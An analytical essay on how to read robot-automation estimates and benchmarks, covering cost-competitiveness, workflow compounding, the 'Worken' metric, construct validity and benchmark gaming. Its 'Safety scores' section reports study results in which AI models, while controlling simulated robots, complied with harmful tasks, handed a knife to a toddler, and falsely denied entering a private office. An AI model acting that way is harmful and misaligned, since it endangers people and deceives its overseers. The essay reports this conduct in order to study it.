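The figures for the 19,000 tasks are estimates based on a range of documents, not on observations of robots attempting the tasks, as 中村 (2026) explains in the Japanese-language article *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか*. Claude assessed the tasks, the time they take, robots' abilities and the costs, and inferred some of the ability ratings from similar work.

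Random rating errors roughly cancel out across so many tasks, but a consistent bias would skew the result. Robotics companies publicise their successes more than their failures, so a model that relies on public documents could easily overrate what robots can do. If one in five E1 tasks belonged in E0, the share of physical work that robots can do would fall from 74% to 64%.

The smallest figures are the most sensitive to error. If every task took up the same amount of working time, 0.3% of 19,000 tasks would be 57. If Claude misjudged the cost of just 57 others, the true cost-competitive share could be double the published one.

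Anthropic compared exposure with what happened to real jobs and found that, over the past 50 years, wages and employment declined more in jobs that were more exposed to robots. Random ratings would be unlikely to produce this pattern, so it is some evidence that the ratings capture a real difference between jobs. However, exposed workers are more likely to be male, less educated and lower paid, and other changes, such as competition from imports, may have hurt the same people.

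The historical comparison also can't show whether 74% is the right level. A rater who scored almost every task one step too high would still put the jobs in much the same order, and the more exposed jobs would still be the ones that declined. Robotics engineers could check the level more directly by rating a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's answers. With 400 tasks, the margin of error on the rate of disagreement would be at most five percentage points, and the ratings would also show whether Claude usually scored tasks too high or too low.

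Even perfect ratings wouldn't predict which jobs will disappear. Researchers once classified about a quarter of US jobs as possible to move abroad, but according to Anthropic's labour-market research, most of those jobs still had healthy employment growth a decade later.

### Why capable robots are still too expensive

A robot is cost-competitive at a task if it can do the work for less than a person would cost. According to 中村, the study compares the yearly cost of the same amount of work. The robot's cost includes purchase, installation, maintenance, electricity and human supervision. A robot that works at half a person's speed for the same number of hours must cost less than half as much per year as the person to be cost-competitive.

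Robots pass this test for tasks that make up 0.3% of working time, less than a hundredth of the work they can do. Choi gives packing as an example of a job where robots can compete, because they can do 97% of its tasks. Welding is much less promising. A robot with a camera can weld, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and inspects the finished joints. Automating all of that would cost about five times as much as paying a person.

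Robot prices have fallen by about 3% a year. The table shows how far they would have to fall before robots become cost-competitive at more work. It also includes a faster rate of decline for comparison.

| Fall in robot prices | Working time that is cost-competitive | Years needed at 3% a year | Years needed at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.8% | 7 | 2 |
| About 70% | 10% | 40 | 12 |

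Anthropic's 40-year forecast depends heavily on the 3% rate. The calculations also assume that wages and the content of jobs don't change. If wages rose relative to other prices, robots would become competitive sooner. 中村 reports that Anthropic also modelled faster progress, because mass production and better abilities could narrow the gap.

The table also shows roughly how expensive robots are now. Assuming that all of a robot's costs fall in proportion to its price, about 9% of working time is spent on work that robots can currently do at 1.25 to 3.4 times the human cost. Most of the other work they can do would cost more than 3.4 times as much as using a human, so a modest discount would make little difference to most employers.

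The cost of running AI models is falling much faster than the price of robots. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (2026) tested nine language models on six tasks with physical robot arms. Between July and October 2026, the lowest recorded cost of execution fell by a factor of 6.2, and the best recorded speed rose by a factor of 4.4. The models were still too imprecise and inefficient to complete the tasks within a practical number of actions.

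How much this helps depends on the model's share of the total cost. If model fees were 20% of a robot's yearly cost, a 6.2-fold fall in fees would cut the total by about 17%, slightly less than the 20% reduction in the table. The saving would be much larger for robots that depend on expensive language models. On the hardest tasks in Playground's forecast, model fees came to about $115 per finished task, enough to pay a person $20 an hour to work on the same task for nearly six hours. After another 6.2-fold fall, the fees would cover a little under an hour of the person's time.

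### Robots' Last Exam

The exposure index gives credit for welding even if robots can't do the rest of a welder's job. Robots' Last Exam (November 2026) tests whether a model can do a complete job. It simulates the workplaces for 16 workflows from real occupations, and whether a model passes depends on the finished product. In the milk-tea workflow, for example, a model that picks up the cup correctly still fails if the drink is wrong.

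*Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a separate benchmark from Robots' Last Exam, also covers professional workflows, but its manufacturing tasks produce plans, control files and inspection documents. A model could do well on it without moving anything. According to its description of manufacturing, a digital plan may not match the physical process, for instance because a part doesn't fit its holder. Robots' Last Exam tests whether a model can handle that kind of mismatch, although the work is simulated except for a paired test on physical hardware.

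With free-floating grippers, Claude Fable 5.2 completed 5 of the 16 workflows and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 2. Each model attempted each workflow only once, so these scores are imprecise. The 95% interval for the true success rate is 14% to 56% for Fable and 3% to 36% for Opus. The exam therefore can't show which is better at this kind of work.

None of the nine models succeeded in any attempt with a simulated robot body. One model's failures alone would be compatible with a true success rate as high as 19%, but together the nine models failed all 144 attempts. Fable succeeded five times with grippers and never with the simulated body, and this difference is also unlikely to be luck. If the body made no difference, the chance that all five successes would come from the attempts with grippers would be only one in 32.

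A floating gripper avoids many of the difficulties of having a body. It can approach a cup from any direction, can reach any distance, and has no elbow that might knock over the milk. A model with a robot body has to plan its movements around these limits while also working out how to make the tea.

*Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026) found a similar problem on RoboWorld, a separate simulated benchmark. Success fell as the robots' degrees of freedom (the number of independent ways they can move) increased. The models succeeded on 18 to 35% of tasks with fixed-base arms, but none of the three completed any of the 25 realistic test tasks, which involved a range of robots.

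The models did better on 25 easier RoboWorld tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 completed eight, the most of any model, and the three models together completed 11. The easier tasks are more useful for training, because a model can learn from occasional successes and partial rewards. They are also more useful for comparing models, since a test that every model fails can't show which is closest to passing.

### Why subtasks pass and workflows fail

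Robots' Last Exam also divides its workflows into 80 subtasks. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 39 of the subtasks (48.75%) but completed only two workflows (12.5%). Someone who saw only the subtask score might think it could do about half of the jobs.

To complete a job, a robot usually has to get every necessary step right. If each of $n$ steps has the same probability of success, $p$, and the steps are independent, the probability of completing the job is

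$$P = p^n$$

A robot that gets each step right 95% of the time has a 0.95²⁰, or 36%, chance of completing 20 steps.

| Reliability per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

To complete a 20-step job nine times out of ten, a robot would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time. A robot that gets one step in 20 wrong would need to cut that to about one in 190.

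The exam has an average of five subtasks per workflow. If Opus had an independent 48.75% chance of completing each subtask, it would complete all five about 2.8% of the time, for an expected 0.4 completed workflows out of 16. Opus completed two. Under the same assumptions, it would complete two or more about 7% of the time.

A better explanation may be that the subtasks were not independent. Some workflows are probably easier than others, so a model's successes tend to cluster in the easier ones. Failures also cluster when one error makes later subtasks impossible. For example, a robot that drops the cup can't fill it, seal it or hand it over.

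In an extreme version of this, each workflow would have five subtasks in a fixed order, and the first failure would make all the later ones fail too. To pass 48.75% of subtasks overall, a model would need a 77% chance of success at each subtask it reached without an earlier failure. It would then complete 27% of workflows, or about four out of 16. Opus's result falls between the two predictions.

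| Assumption | Workflows completed out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Subtasks are independent | 0.4 on average |
| The first failure ruins the rest | 4.3 on average |
| Claude Opus 5.5's actual result | 2 |

If the failures were independent, developers would need to improve many separate skills. If early mistakes caused most of the failures, developers might gain more by improving the first few steps or by teaching the model to notice and correct mistakes. Publishing the first subtask that failed in each workflow would help them decide.

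Correcting mistakes can make a robot much more likely to finish a job. A robot with 95% reliability per step has a 36% chance of completing 20 steps. If it always noticed a failure and could try once more, its reliability per step would rise to 99.75%, and its chance of completing all 20 steps would rise to 95%. If it could notice and retry only half of its failures, the chance would be 59%. However, many mistakes in real jobs can't be undone, such as putting sugar in a drink that shouldn't have any.

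Workflow scores can also stay low while a robot's skills improve steadily. If a job has five independent subtasks, raising the success rate on each from 30% to 50% raises the completion rate only from 0.2% to 3%. At 70% per subtask, the robot completes 17% of jobs, and at 90% it completes 59%. A measure that counts only finished jobs may therefore show almost no progress for years and then rise quickly, even without a breakthrough. Subtask scores show improvement earlier, but they exaggerate how much useful work the robot can do.

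### AgiBot's work-hour

In October 2026 AgiBot, a large manufacturer of humanoids, proposed measuring the work that robots do after customers start using them. *World’s Biggest Humanoid Robot Maker Wants To Change How We Measure Robot* (Koetsier, 2026) describes the unit, the "Worken", as an "effective intelligent work hour". The name combines "work" with "token", the unit AI companies usually use to count a language model's output. AgiBot's co-founder, Peng Zhihui, thinks the industry has made great technological progress but still has to establish how much productive work its robots do.

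The calculation multiplies three numbers:

$$W = N \times H \times e$$

- $W$ is the number of Workens.
- $N$ is the number of active robots.
- $H$ is the number of hours each robot works autonomously.
- $e$ is the output efficiency ratio, which compares the robot's output with a benchmark such as an average person's.

If 100 robots each work autonomously for 16 hours a day at 40% of a person's pace, they produce 640 Workens a day, as much as 80 people working eight-hour shifts.

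This measure has some advantages over a benchmark score. A robot can't earn many Workens from one impressive demonstration, and the hours when somebody steers it by remote control don't count. Slow robots also get credit for working through the night. But AgiBot would need a clear rule for when a robot counts as autonomous. If one person watches ten robots and helps whenever they get stuck, one company might count all of the robots' hours while another might count only the hours without help.

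The efficiency ratio is just as open to dispute. A robot that packs 60 boxes an hour has a ratio of 0.6 if the human benchmark is 100 boxes, but 0.8 if it is 75. A manufacturer that chose the lower benchmark would gain a third more Workens for the same output. The ratio should also account for quality, since a crushed box may cost the customer more than an unpacked one.

Total Workens also depend on fleet size, which benefits companies that make many robots. Doubling the number of identical robots doubles the total, even though none of them has learned anything. The total also doesn't show whether a fleet can do one job or fifty. Workens per robot, reported separately for each kind of job, would be more useful for judging progress toward embodied AGI.

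Customers could make the comparison in Anthropic's study themselves by dividing a robot's cost by the Workens it produces. A robot that costs $60,000 a year, including supervision, and works 16 hours a day for 300 days at 40% of a person's pace produces 1,920 Workens, at about $31 each. If better software raised its pace to 60%, the cost would fall to about $21. An employer who pays workers $25 an hour, including benefits, would save money only with the faster version.

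## Checking whether a score reflects the capability it names

In October 2026, the Chinese AI company SenseTime and its partners published *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, a report on GPT-6 Astra's performance on 12 simulated benchmarks and eight physical robots. The model succeeded in all 120 episodes of LIBERO-Long++, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm does several tabletop chores in order. On physical robots, it failed all 11 attempts to push a plug into a socket.

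Both results are probably accurate, but what they show about the model is less clear. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. An arithmetic test in very small print has poor construct validity because some children will fail it only because they need glasses. A robot benchmark has a similar problem if a policy can pass by repeating a memorised movement, or if it fails only because no camera shows the socket. Readers can look for such problems by checking whether a score holds up in changed scenes, on a real robot, with a different body, and within a realistic limit on time and money.

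### Memorised movements

LIBERO is a set of simulated tabletop tasks, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. It became the most widely used test for VLAs, and by 2025 many of them scored above 90%. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that the test tasks were the same as the training tasks, except that the objects' starting positions differed by so little that a person could hardly see it. A policy could therefore score well by replaying a movement from its training.

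They found several signs of this. When they replaced the salad dressing with alphabet soup, the policy picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing, the gripper went to the bottle's usual spot and closed on nothing. When they changed the instruction to "xxx", the robot still reached for the salad dressing. A policy that could put a bowl on the stove and could also turn the stove on failed when told to do one and then the other.

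LIBERO-PRO turns such changes into a benchmark by varying the objects' appearance and positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself and the surroundings. Three VLAs (OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5) had scored above 90% on the original LIBERO, but their success rates fell sharply when the positions or tasks changed, in many cases to 0%. On one group of tasks with changed positions, π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time while the other two never did, a difference that was not visible in their original scores.

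The policies performed better with new wording and new colours, but Zhou and colleagues consider much of this robustness an illusion, because rewording an instruction has no effect on a policy that ignores it. This makes an average across different kinds of change hard to interpret. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026), for example, gives a mean over four kinds of change, with 200 episodes of each. A policy that only replayed movements might score 95% with altered objects, 95% with new wording, and 0% with new positions or new tasks, and its mean of 47.5% would look like partial understanding.

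Another benchmark, *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), varies seven features of the original tasks. The table lists success rates for OpenVLA and a later version.

| What changed | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 0.8% | 56.4% |
| Robot's starting pose | 3.5% | 31.9% |
| Wording | 23.0% | 79.5% |
| Lighting | 8.1% | 88.7% |
| Background | 34.8% | 93.3% |
| Image noise | 15.2% | 75.8% |
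| Layout of objects | 28.5% | 74.2% |
| All changes | 15.6% | 69.6% |

The later version performed almost as well with a new background but failed two times in three when the arm started from a different pose. One would expect this from a policy that has learned a path through space, because the same path from a new starting point ends in the wrong place.

### What 2026 systems score on the same tests

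Newer robot models' scores drop much less when the tasks are changed. *ΔWAM* (2026) presents a model that scored 98.2% on the original LIBERO tasks and 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 96.75% and 80.03% for a model called ABot-M0, which had no extra training for the changed versions. The 80.03% comes from 10,030 episodes, so chance can't explain the drop. ABot-M0's scores also varied by task, falling from 92% to 75.5% on LIBERO's longest tasks.

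On LIBERO-PRO, the largest improvement came from a general language model. SenseTime and its partners ran GPT-6 Astra on 800 episodes with changed tasks or swapped positions, the two changes on which the 2025 policies had done poorly. The model succeeded in 98.3% of them, and in 99.3% when it could take more steps. π0.5 scored 1 or 2% with changed tasks and 8 to 38% with swapped positions, depending on the group of tasks.

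Astra can't have got this score by replaying a fixed path, because a fixed path would have missed the swapped objects. But for each basic task, it had notes from an earlier period of exploration, which covered strategy and recovering from mistakes but contained no coordinates or sequences of movements. The result is therefore strong evidence that Astra looks at where things are before it acts, and weaker evidence that it could do a task nobody had prepared it for. Astra's success rate was 57.1% on RoboLab, which provides no training set to prepare from, although RoboLab's tasks may also be harder.

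### How much help the model had

The highest scores in the SenseTime report depended on generous conditions. Astra could study successful demonstrations of most tasks beforehand, write itself notes and code, and take up to ten times as many steps as the benchmark normally allows.

| Benchmark | Best earlier result | Astra, normal step limit | Astra, up to ten times the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long++ (chains of tabletop chores) | 82.0% | 97.5% | 100.0% |
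| LIBERO-PRO (changed tasks and positions) | 92.6% | 98.3% | 99.3% |
| RoboLab (tabletop tasks, no demonstrations) | 42.9% | 57.1% | 69.2% |
| RoboDojo (varied two-armed tasks) | 31.4% | 27.6% | 81.9% |
| Bench2Dex (dexterous hands) | 25.5% | 25.6% | 61.5% |
| BEHAVIOR (long household activities) | 14.8% | 37.0% | Not tried |
| LHPR-VLN (long navigation) | 5.3% | 21.1% | 28.9% |

Letting Astra see demonstrations is fair in a comparison with VLAs, which train on the same recordings. On four tasks from SIMPLE, a humanoid benchmark, the demonstrations raised Astra's success rate from 70.8% to 90.8%. But a household that wants a robot to use its air fryer usually won't have recordings of a robot using that one. The effect also depends on how the model uses the recordings. SenseTime and its partners cite another study in which a single demonstration made Astra worse at RoboDojo.

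Extra steps helped most when Astra could detect that something had gone wrong and try again. On RoboDojo, they let it finish about three-quarters of the episodes it had left incomplete at the normal limit. They helped little with long navigation, where Astra lost track of its plan, and not at all with mistakes it couldn't undo. In one episode, the cup fell over early and Astra stood it up and carried on pouring, but it could no longer pass because the liquid had spilled.

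Scores also depended on how the model controlled the robot. On BEHAVIOR, the same Astra model completed 1% of tasks when it had to specify the angle of every joint and 37% when it specified where the hands should go. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) cites a similar finding from CaP-X, a benchmark for models that write robot-control code, where success rates depended on the ready-made functions its designers supplied. Different testers can also get different results from the same model on the same tasks. NVIDIA measured Astra at 74.8% on RoboLab, almost 18 points above SenseTime's figure at the normal step limit.

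SenseTime and its partners tried several changes, one at a time, on RoboDojo. The last column is the average number of tokens per episode, which they estimate cost about a dollar per million.

| Set-up | Success rate | Tokens, millions |
|---|---|---|
| A VLA (π0.5) alone | 6.9% | None |
| Astra specifies joint angles | 9.7% | 1.1 |
| Astra specifies hand positions (the starting point) | 15.6% | 2.6 |
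| It also chooses how many movements to send at once | 20.0% | 1.1 |
| An assistant model checks the result of each action | 24.7% | 2.7 |
| A VLA proposes movements and Astra reviews them in fours | 25.8% | 2.8 |
| Astra studies demonstrations | 29.7% | 9.6 |
| Astra studies demonstrations and reviews a VLA's proposals | 54.2% | 19.3 |

Most of these figures come from three runs of each of 42 tasks, so a difference of less than about ten points could easily be luck. The combination in the last row is clearly better than the starting point, but it uses more than seven times as many tokens. Astra's RoboDojo score ranges from 9.7% to 81.9% depending on the set-up, so a score quoted without the set-up is of little use.

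### Time and money

RoboDojo's normal limits allow between 8 and 76 seconds of robot movement. Astra spent an average of 55 minutes computing those movements. The delay didn't affect its score because the simulator pauses while the model computes. With ten times the steps, an episode took more than three hours on average. Even on LIBERO-Long++, where Astra rarely failed, each episode took nearly an hour and cost about a dollar in tokens.

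Physical robots were no faster. Putting a pen in a holder took over four hours and cost $55. One humanoid stood still for about 90% of each run while Astra processed.

A slow robot can still be useful if nothing else in the room is changing. SenseTime and its partners tested what happens when things do change by building a simulated apartment in which time keeps passing while the model thinks. The model Astra watched an egg through the robot's camera and correctly decided to turn off the burner when the egg had set, but the burner wasn't off until about 90 seconds later, and by then the egg had charred. In another run, it opened the refrigerator to put milk away, started carrying fruit instead, and left the door open for nearly eight minutes. It also failed to turn off an unfamiliar tap, and the sink overflowed.

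These runs are too few to estimate how often Astra would burn an egg, but they show that pausing the simulator removes a class of failures from the score.

### A real robot

For the hardware tests, SenseTime and its partners removed the demonstrations and usually replaced the step limit with a one-hour time limit. A person judged the outcome. Astra succeeded in 17 of 18 attempts to pick up and place rigid objects. One robot with an arm on a wheeled base completed 9 of 23 navigation and search attempts. Plug insertion failed on all three robot arms that tried it.

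The samples are small, but the contrast is clear. The 95% interval runs from 74% to 99% for picking and placing, and from 0% to 26% for plugs.

The plug failures also show why retrying worked better in simulation. A real arm that bumps into a socket may exceed its safety limits and stop, and Astra couldn't restart it. On one arm, two of three attempts ended with a collision fault. Other robots overheated. A torso fault ended both of a mobile robot's attempts to collect flowers, and one robot hand reached 62°C after repeated grasps. In a simulator that doesn't model heat or safety stops, all these attempts could have continued.

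SenseTime and its partners conclude that Astra has mostly achieved what they call "embodied competence", but that its intelligence isn't yet practical for real robots. The second claim has good support. The first is reasonable if competence means working out what to do and, given enough time, usually doing it with rigid objects on a table, but it is too generous if competence includes plugging in a lamp. The report covers only GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out the following month.

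### The same program in simulation and on hardware

The SenseTime results don't measure the sim-to-real gap on its own, because the physical robots lacked the demonstrations and extra steps as well as the simulator. A cleaner test keeps everything the same except the physics. The team behind Robots' Last Exam, whose workflows defeated every model with a robot body, did this for three short tasks:

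- pouring water, in which the tilt of the container controls the flow
- wiping a whiteboard, in which the result depends on continuous contact
- lifting a rubbish bag, which changes shape as the gripper closes

The team matched the simulated scene to the real one, including the dimensions, cameras and gripper. After GPT-6 Astra had debugged its control programs in simulation, the team froze the programs and prompts. According to Sina, the programs succeeded in 85.6% of hardware trials. On each task, the success rate was 8 to 13 percentage points lower than in simulation. The team also compared measurements such as how much writing was left on the board, because a wipe that barely passes in one setting might pass easily in the other.

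This is good evidence that the simulator handles liquids, contact and soft materials well enough for short tasks. Its errors were also in the expected direction, since developers had tuned the programs in simulation. The size of the gap is less certain without the number of trials. If there were 30 trials on each side, the margin of error on an eight-point gap would be about 15 points.

The test doesn't establish that the exam's scores for whole jobs would carry over to hardware. If a robot succeeds at each step 96% of the time in simulation and 85.6% of the time on hardware, and the steps are independent, it will complete a five-step job 82% of the time in simulation but 46% of the time on hardware. The paired test also used a pair of ARX arms, whereas the exam simulates a different robot on a mobile base. Because all the programs came from one model, the results can't show whether simulation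 ranks different models correctly.

Evidence from other work has the same limit. SenseTime and its partners note that simulation has predicted real results for short tabletop tasks, including a few with soft objects, but that nobody has yet shown this for long household activities. They add that an error in the simulation can look like good or bad behaviour by the robot. For example, if a simulated hinge is too loose, a robot will seem to have learned to open a door that it couldn't open in reality.

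### A different body

Astra controlled all eight physical robots, including single arms, a humanoid and a mobile base, without any training for them. Most trained policies couldn't match that range. But the tasks differed from robot to robot, so the results mostly can't show how much a robot's body affects performance.

Flower arranging is one of the few tasks that Astra attempted with two kinds of robot. With a single arm, Astra held the stem above the vase but dropped the flower beside it, because the opening was outside the wrist camera's view. The two-armed robot had the same blind spot, but Astra pointed the free arm's camera at the vase and then put the flower in. A tester who had used only the single arm might have mistaken the camera's limited view for an inability to aim.

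A more complicated hand can require more help from people. With one pair of many-jointed hands, Astra failed all three attempts to grasp objects using code it had written itself. It picked up a toy in all three attempts when it used grasping scripts that a person had written, so that result partly measures the scripts.

*Embodied First Exam* tests models on nine types of simulated robot, including humanoids, four-legged robots, flying robots and a wheeled car. Testing this many types can show whether an ability depends on one body, if the benchmark's makers publish the results for each type. An average score could hide the fact that a model which drives well can't hold objects.

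### When the pass condition is wrong

A score can also mislead because the rule for success doesn't match the task. In a BEHAVIOR task that involves cooking bacon, the bacon counts as cooked once it has reached a certain temperature, so a robot can pass even if it burns the bacon or leaves the stove on. A rule can also be stricter than the instruction. In one Bench2Dex task, the robot is instructed to put three condiments in a box, but it fails unless the soy sauce and vinegar bottles are left upright, a requirement that isn't in the instruction.

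SenseTime and its partners would replace such rules with a judgement of the whole episode. For breakfast, they would give some credit for toast, more for eggs, toast and coffee, and less if the food arrived after the resident had to leave. They would also penalise leaving the refrigerator open. This is closer to what people want from a robot, but it requires somebody to decide how much credit each item should get, and it needs reliable judges. SenseTime and its partners cite a study in which AI models judging robots' assembly work had a balanced accuracy of at most 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

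### Safety scores

Results from written safety tests may not carry over to robots. Bhamidipaty and colleagues gave the five latest publicly available Claude models the same six everyday situations, both as written hypotheticals and as simulations in which the model controlled a robot. The models behaved much worse when controlling the robot. For example, Haiku 5.5 delivered a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 runs. In 62 of 100 runs, Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had.

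The two failures probably need different remedies. If Haiku didn't understand what was in front of it, better vision might have prevented the knife incidents, but it wouldn't stop a model from denying something it already suspected was true.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues warn that these aren't real-world rates, so the first result doesn't mean there is a 30% chance that a household robot will hand a child a knife. The comparison between writing and acting is more informative because both were tested in the same situations. It shows that a good score in text can greatly overstate how safely a model will control a robot.

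Other researchers have tested whether models refuse harmful instructions. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) compares refusals in text, in simulation and on a physical two-armed robot, using five unsafe tasks with objects such as a burner, a toaster and a brick. According to its subtitle, refusal "does not survive robot control". In RoboHarm, the original study of those tasks, GPT-6 Astra completed 60 of 100 harmful trials and refused only two, according to the SenseTime report.

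The other 38 trials make it hard to turn this into a safety score. Astra neither refused nor finished them, so it may have avoided harm only through lack of skill. A more skilful model that refused just as often would look more dangerous. *SayDo* (2026), which tests six models on 11 simulated tasks, addresses this by reporting control tasks and safe alternatives alongside the rate of unsafe actions. A robot that does nothing would never take an unsafe action, but it would fail the control tasks. The author cautions that a good result doesn't certify a model as safe to put in a robot.

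### Why demonstration videos are weak evidence

A video can prove that a robot did something once, but the company chooses which attempt to show. If a robot succeeds 5% of the time and the company films 50 independent attempts, the company has a 92% chance of recording at least one success.

Selection can happen in careful research too. One of the robot arms in the SenseTime report folded clothes successfully in all three counted attempts, but the count omits two earlier runs in which the instructions were incomplete. Leaving them out was reasonable, and the report discloses it, but someone who saw only a video of the three successes wouldn't know. If both earlier runs had failed, counting them would have lowered the success rate from 100% to 60%.

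Viewers also can't tell whether a tester put the mug exactly where the robot needed it. Zhou and colleagues found that moving an object slightly caused some policies to fail even though they had looked almost perfect.

Video editing can hide how slowly a robot works. Another arm in the SenseTime report took 196 minutes to fold a dark-blue cloth, which would make a smooth two-minute film at a hundred times normal speed. Cuts are harder to detect than sped-up footage, and they can remove a dropped object or a person putting it back.

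It can be just as hard to tell whether a person is controlling the robot, because a recording of someone steering it remotely looks much like a recording of a policy at work. Human help can also be subtler. In the cloth-folding trials, an operator had to approve each movement before the arm made it, which the robot's motion would not reveal.

A continuous recording with a visible clock would rule out most editing. An outsider could choose the room and objects on the day, and the company could state who or what was in control. Viewers would still need to know the number of attempts and see the failures to learn the success rate.

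## Guarding against saturation and gaming

Even an honest count of every attempt becomes less informative when developers start working toward it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* similarly argues that robot benchmarks become less valuable when they are popular enough for people to cheat on them.

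Goodhart's law can apply even when nobody cheats. A robot's score depends partly on general ability and partly on things that help only with that test, such as knowing where the bowl usually stands. While few people care about a test, developers have little reason to work on the test-specific part, so a higher score usually means a better robot. If first place attracts investors, developers may work on whichever part is easier to improve.

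Gaming a benchmark means raising the score without a matching rise in the ability it is meant to measure. A benchmark is saturated when top systems score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. Either problem can occur without the other.

### Four ways to reach a high score

Ideally, developers solve a benchmark because their systems became more capable. The evidence for this is strongest when the tasks are new to the system. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a test in which the model had to work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. On 96% of the levels, the model used fewer actions than the median person who tried them.

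Developers can also train directly for a test. In March 2026 alone, 79 papers reported results on LIBERO, whose tasks some robot policies had memorised. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues showed that a high LIBERO score requires little ability. They built a model that had only 90 million parameters and could not read instructions, and it scored at or near the best published results. They also checked for "creeping overfitting", in which a research community gradually adapts its methods to a test it keeps reusing.

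A third possibility is that somebody published only the best of several results. The score may be real, but readers who don't know about the other results will overestimate the system.

Finally, a score may have risen because the rules changed. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model select notes to carry forward. It scored 99.9% with a harness that also preserved its internal reasoning between requests. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported the second score and described the benchmark as saturated. Both scores are legitimate, but anyone who compared the 99.9% with an older model's result on the standard harness could mistake a gain of up to 37 points from the harness for progress in the model.

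### The retirement of RoboDojo-RC

RoboDojo-RC is a set of 18 tasks on physical robots, divided into tiers of difficulty. Robocurve, a company that tests robot models, retired it in November 2026 after GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97% over 120 trials on the six Tier 1 tasks.

The name comes from an academic benchmark that *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced in July. The benchmark also has 18 physical tasks, six for each of three two-armed robots: the ARX X5, the Piper and the Piper X. The tasks require precise alignment, memory or long sequences of steps. Before each trial, an evaluator lays a transparent image of the planned layout over the live camera picture and moves the objects until the two match. Three people then score the recording without knowing which policy they are watching. They give credit for completed steps as well as for finishing the task, and the trial's score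 is the average of the three.

Partial credit may explain an apparent contradiction in Astra's results. The model reportedly capped a pen in only 60% of attempts. If pen-capping was one of the six Tier 1 tasks and each task had 20 trials, that would be eight failures, but a plain success rate of 97% over all 120 trials would mean only about four.

Either pen-capping belongs to a higher tier or the 97% includes partial credit. If it includes partial credit, Astra's rate of full success on Tier 1 is at most 93%. Suppose Astra completed every trial of the other five tasks. It would have 112 full successes, and its eight failed attempts at the pen would need to earn about 55% of full marks on average to bring the total to 97%. That is plausible for a robot that picks up the pen and the cap but can't fit them together. Playground also writes that the best language model "fully finishes" one in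 ten of RoboDojo-RC's hardest tasks, which suggests that unfinished attempts earn something.

Whichever explanation is right, Tier 1 was no longer useful for comparing the best models. If 97% is treated as a success rate, a tester would need about 765 trials per model to reliably distinguish it from 99%. On the hardest tasks, about 60 trials per model would be enough to distinguish a 10% success rate from a 30% one.

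This is a good argument for retiring Tier 1, but not the harder tasks. Keeping them would also have let people check Playground's projection that a model could finish nine in ten of them within a year. The best reason to drop every task is the work of maintaining the robots, resetting the objects and watching the trials. If Robocurve replaces RoboDojo-RC with a harder benchmark, it could keep a few of the old tasks so that readers can compare the two sets of scores.

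### Hidden and regenerated tasks

Artificial Analysis lets models practise in some rooms and scores them in new ones, because developers can't memorise scenes they have never seen. Chen and colleagues instead publish the layouts that determine a policy's score, so that anyone can repeat the test, and then run the policy on hidden layouts to check that it does about as well there.

Both methods hide the arrangement of the scene but not the task. A developer who knows that the robot will have to load a dishwasher can still collect thousands of demonstrations of that chore. The robot may become good at it, but the score will overstate how well the robot would do at a chore nobody had announced.

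Hidden tests also become less reliable with use. When a language model running on a company's servers controls the robot, the company receives the test images and instructions and could add them to its training data, even by accident. Testers can replace the scenes regularly, but each new set may be slightly easier or harder than the last, which makes scores from different years harder to compare.

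RoboDojo has another safeguard that works poorly for the strongest models. To get a verified place in its ranking, developers must release the exact model they tested, along with their code and settings, so that outsiders can look for tricks. But companies such as OpenAI don't release their leading models, so results for those models can only appear separately as unverified entries.

### Blind comparisons and unfinished trials

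In *RoboArena*, a central server picks two policies at random and sends an evaluator only the internet addresses of the computers running them. The evaluator sets up a scene, writes an instruction and runs both policies from closely matched starting positions. They then score each policy's progress from 0 to 100, choose a winner and explain the choice.

The first RoboArena study used a robot arm at each of seven universities and made 612 blind comparisons among seven policies. To check the resulting ranking, the researchers also ran every policy on every task, which took 4,284 episodes. The ranking from the blind comparisons was closer to this exhaustive ranking than the one from conventional testing at a single site. RoboArena is also hard to saturate, because evaluators can choose more difficult tasks as policies improve.

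The researchers argued that no single party could easily sway the results. But in June 2026, Pertsch announced in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena* that the maintainers had seen some evidence of manipulation and had taken steps to protect the benchmark. According to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us*, some teams volunteered as evaluators but often didn't complete all their assigned comparisons.

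A comparison may go unfinished simply because a robot breaks down, but an evaluator who chooses which comparisons to abandon can greatly distort the results. Suppose two policies are equally good and each wins 50 of 100 comparisons. If an evaluator who favours the first policy abandons half of the comparisons it is losing, the record will contain 50 wins and 25 losses. Its odds of winning will appear to be 2 to 1, equivalent to a lead of about 120 points on a chess-style rating scale.

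Hiding the policies' names may not stop evaluators from selectively abandoning comparisons. A team that runs its policy on its own computer might recognise that computer's address, or notice requests arriving just as it starts a trial. RoboArena could make selective abandonment easier to spot by publishing the share of assigned comparisons that each evaluator finishes.

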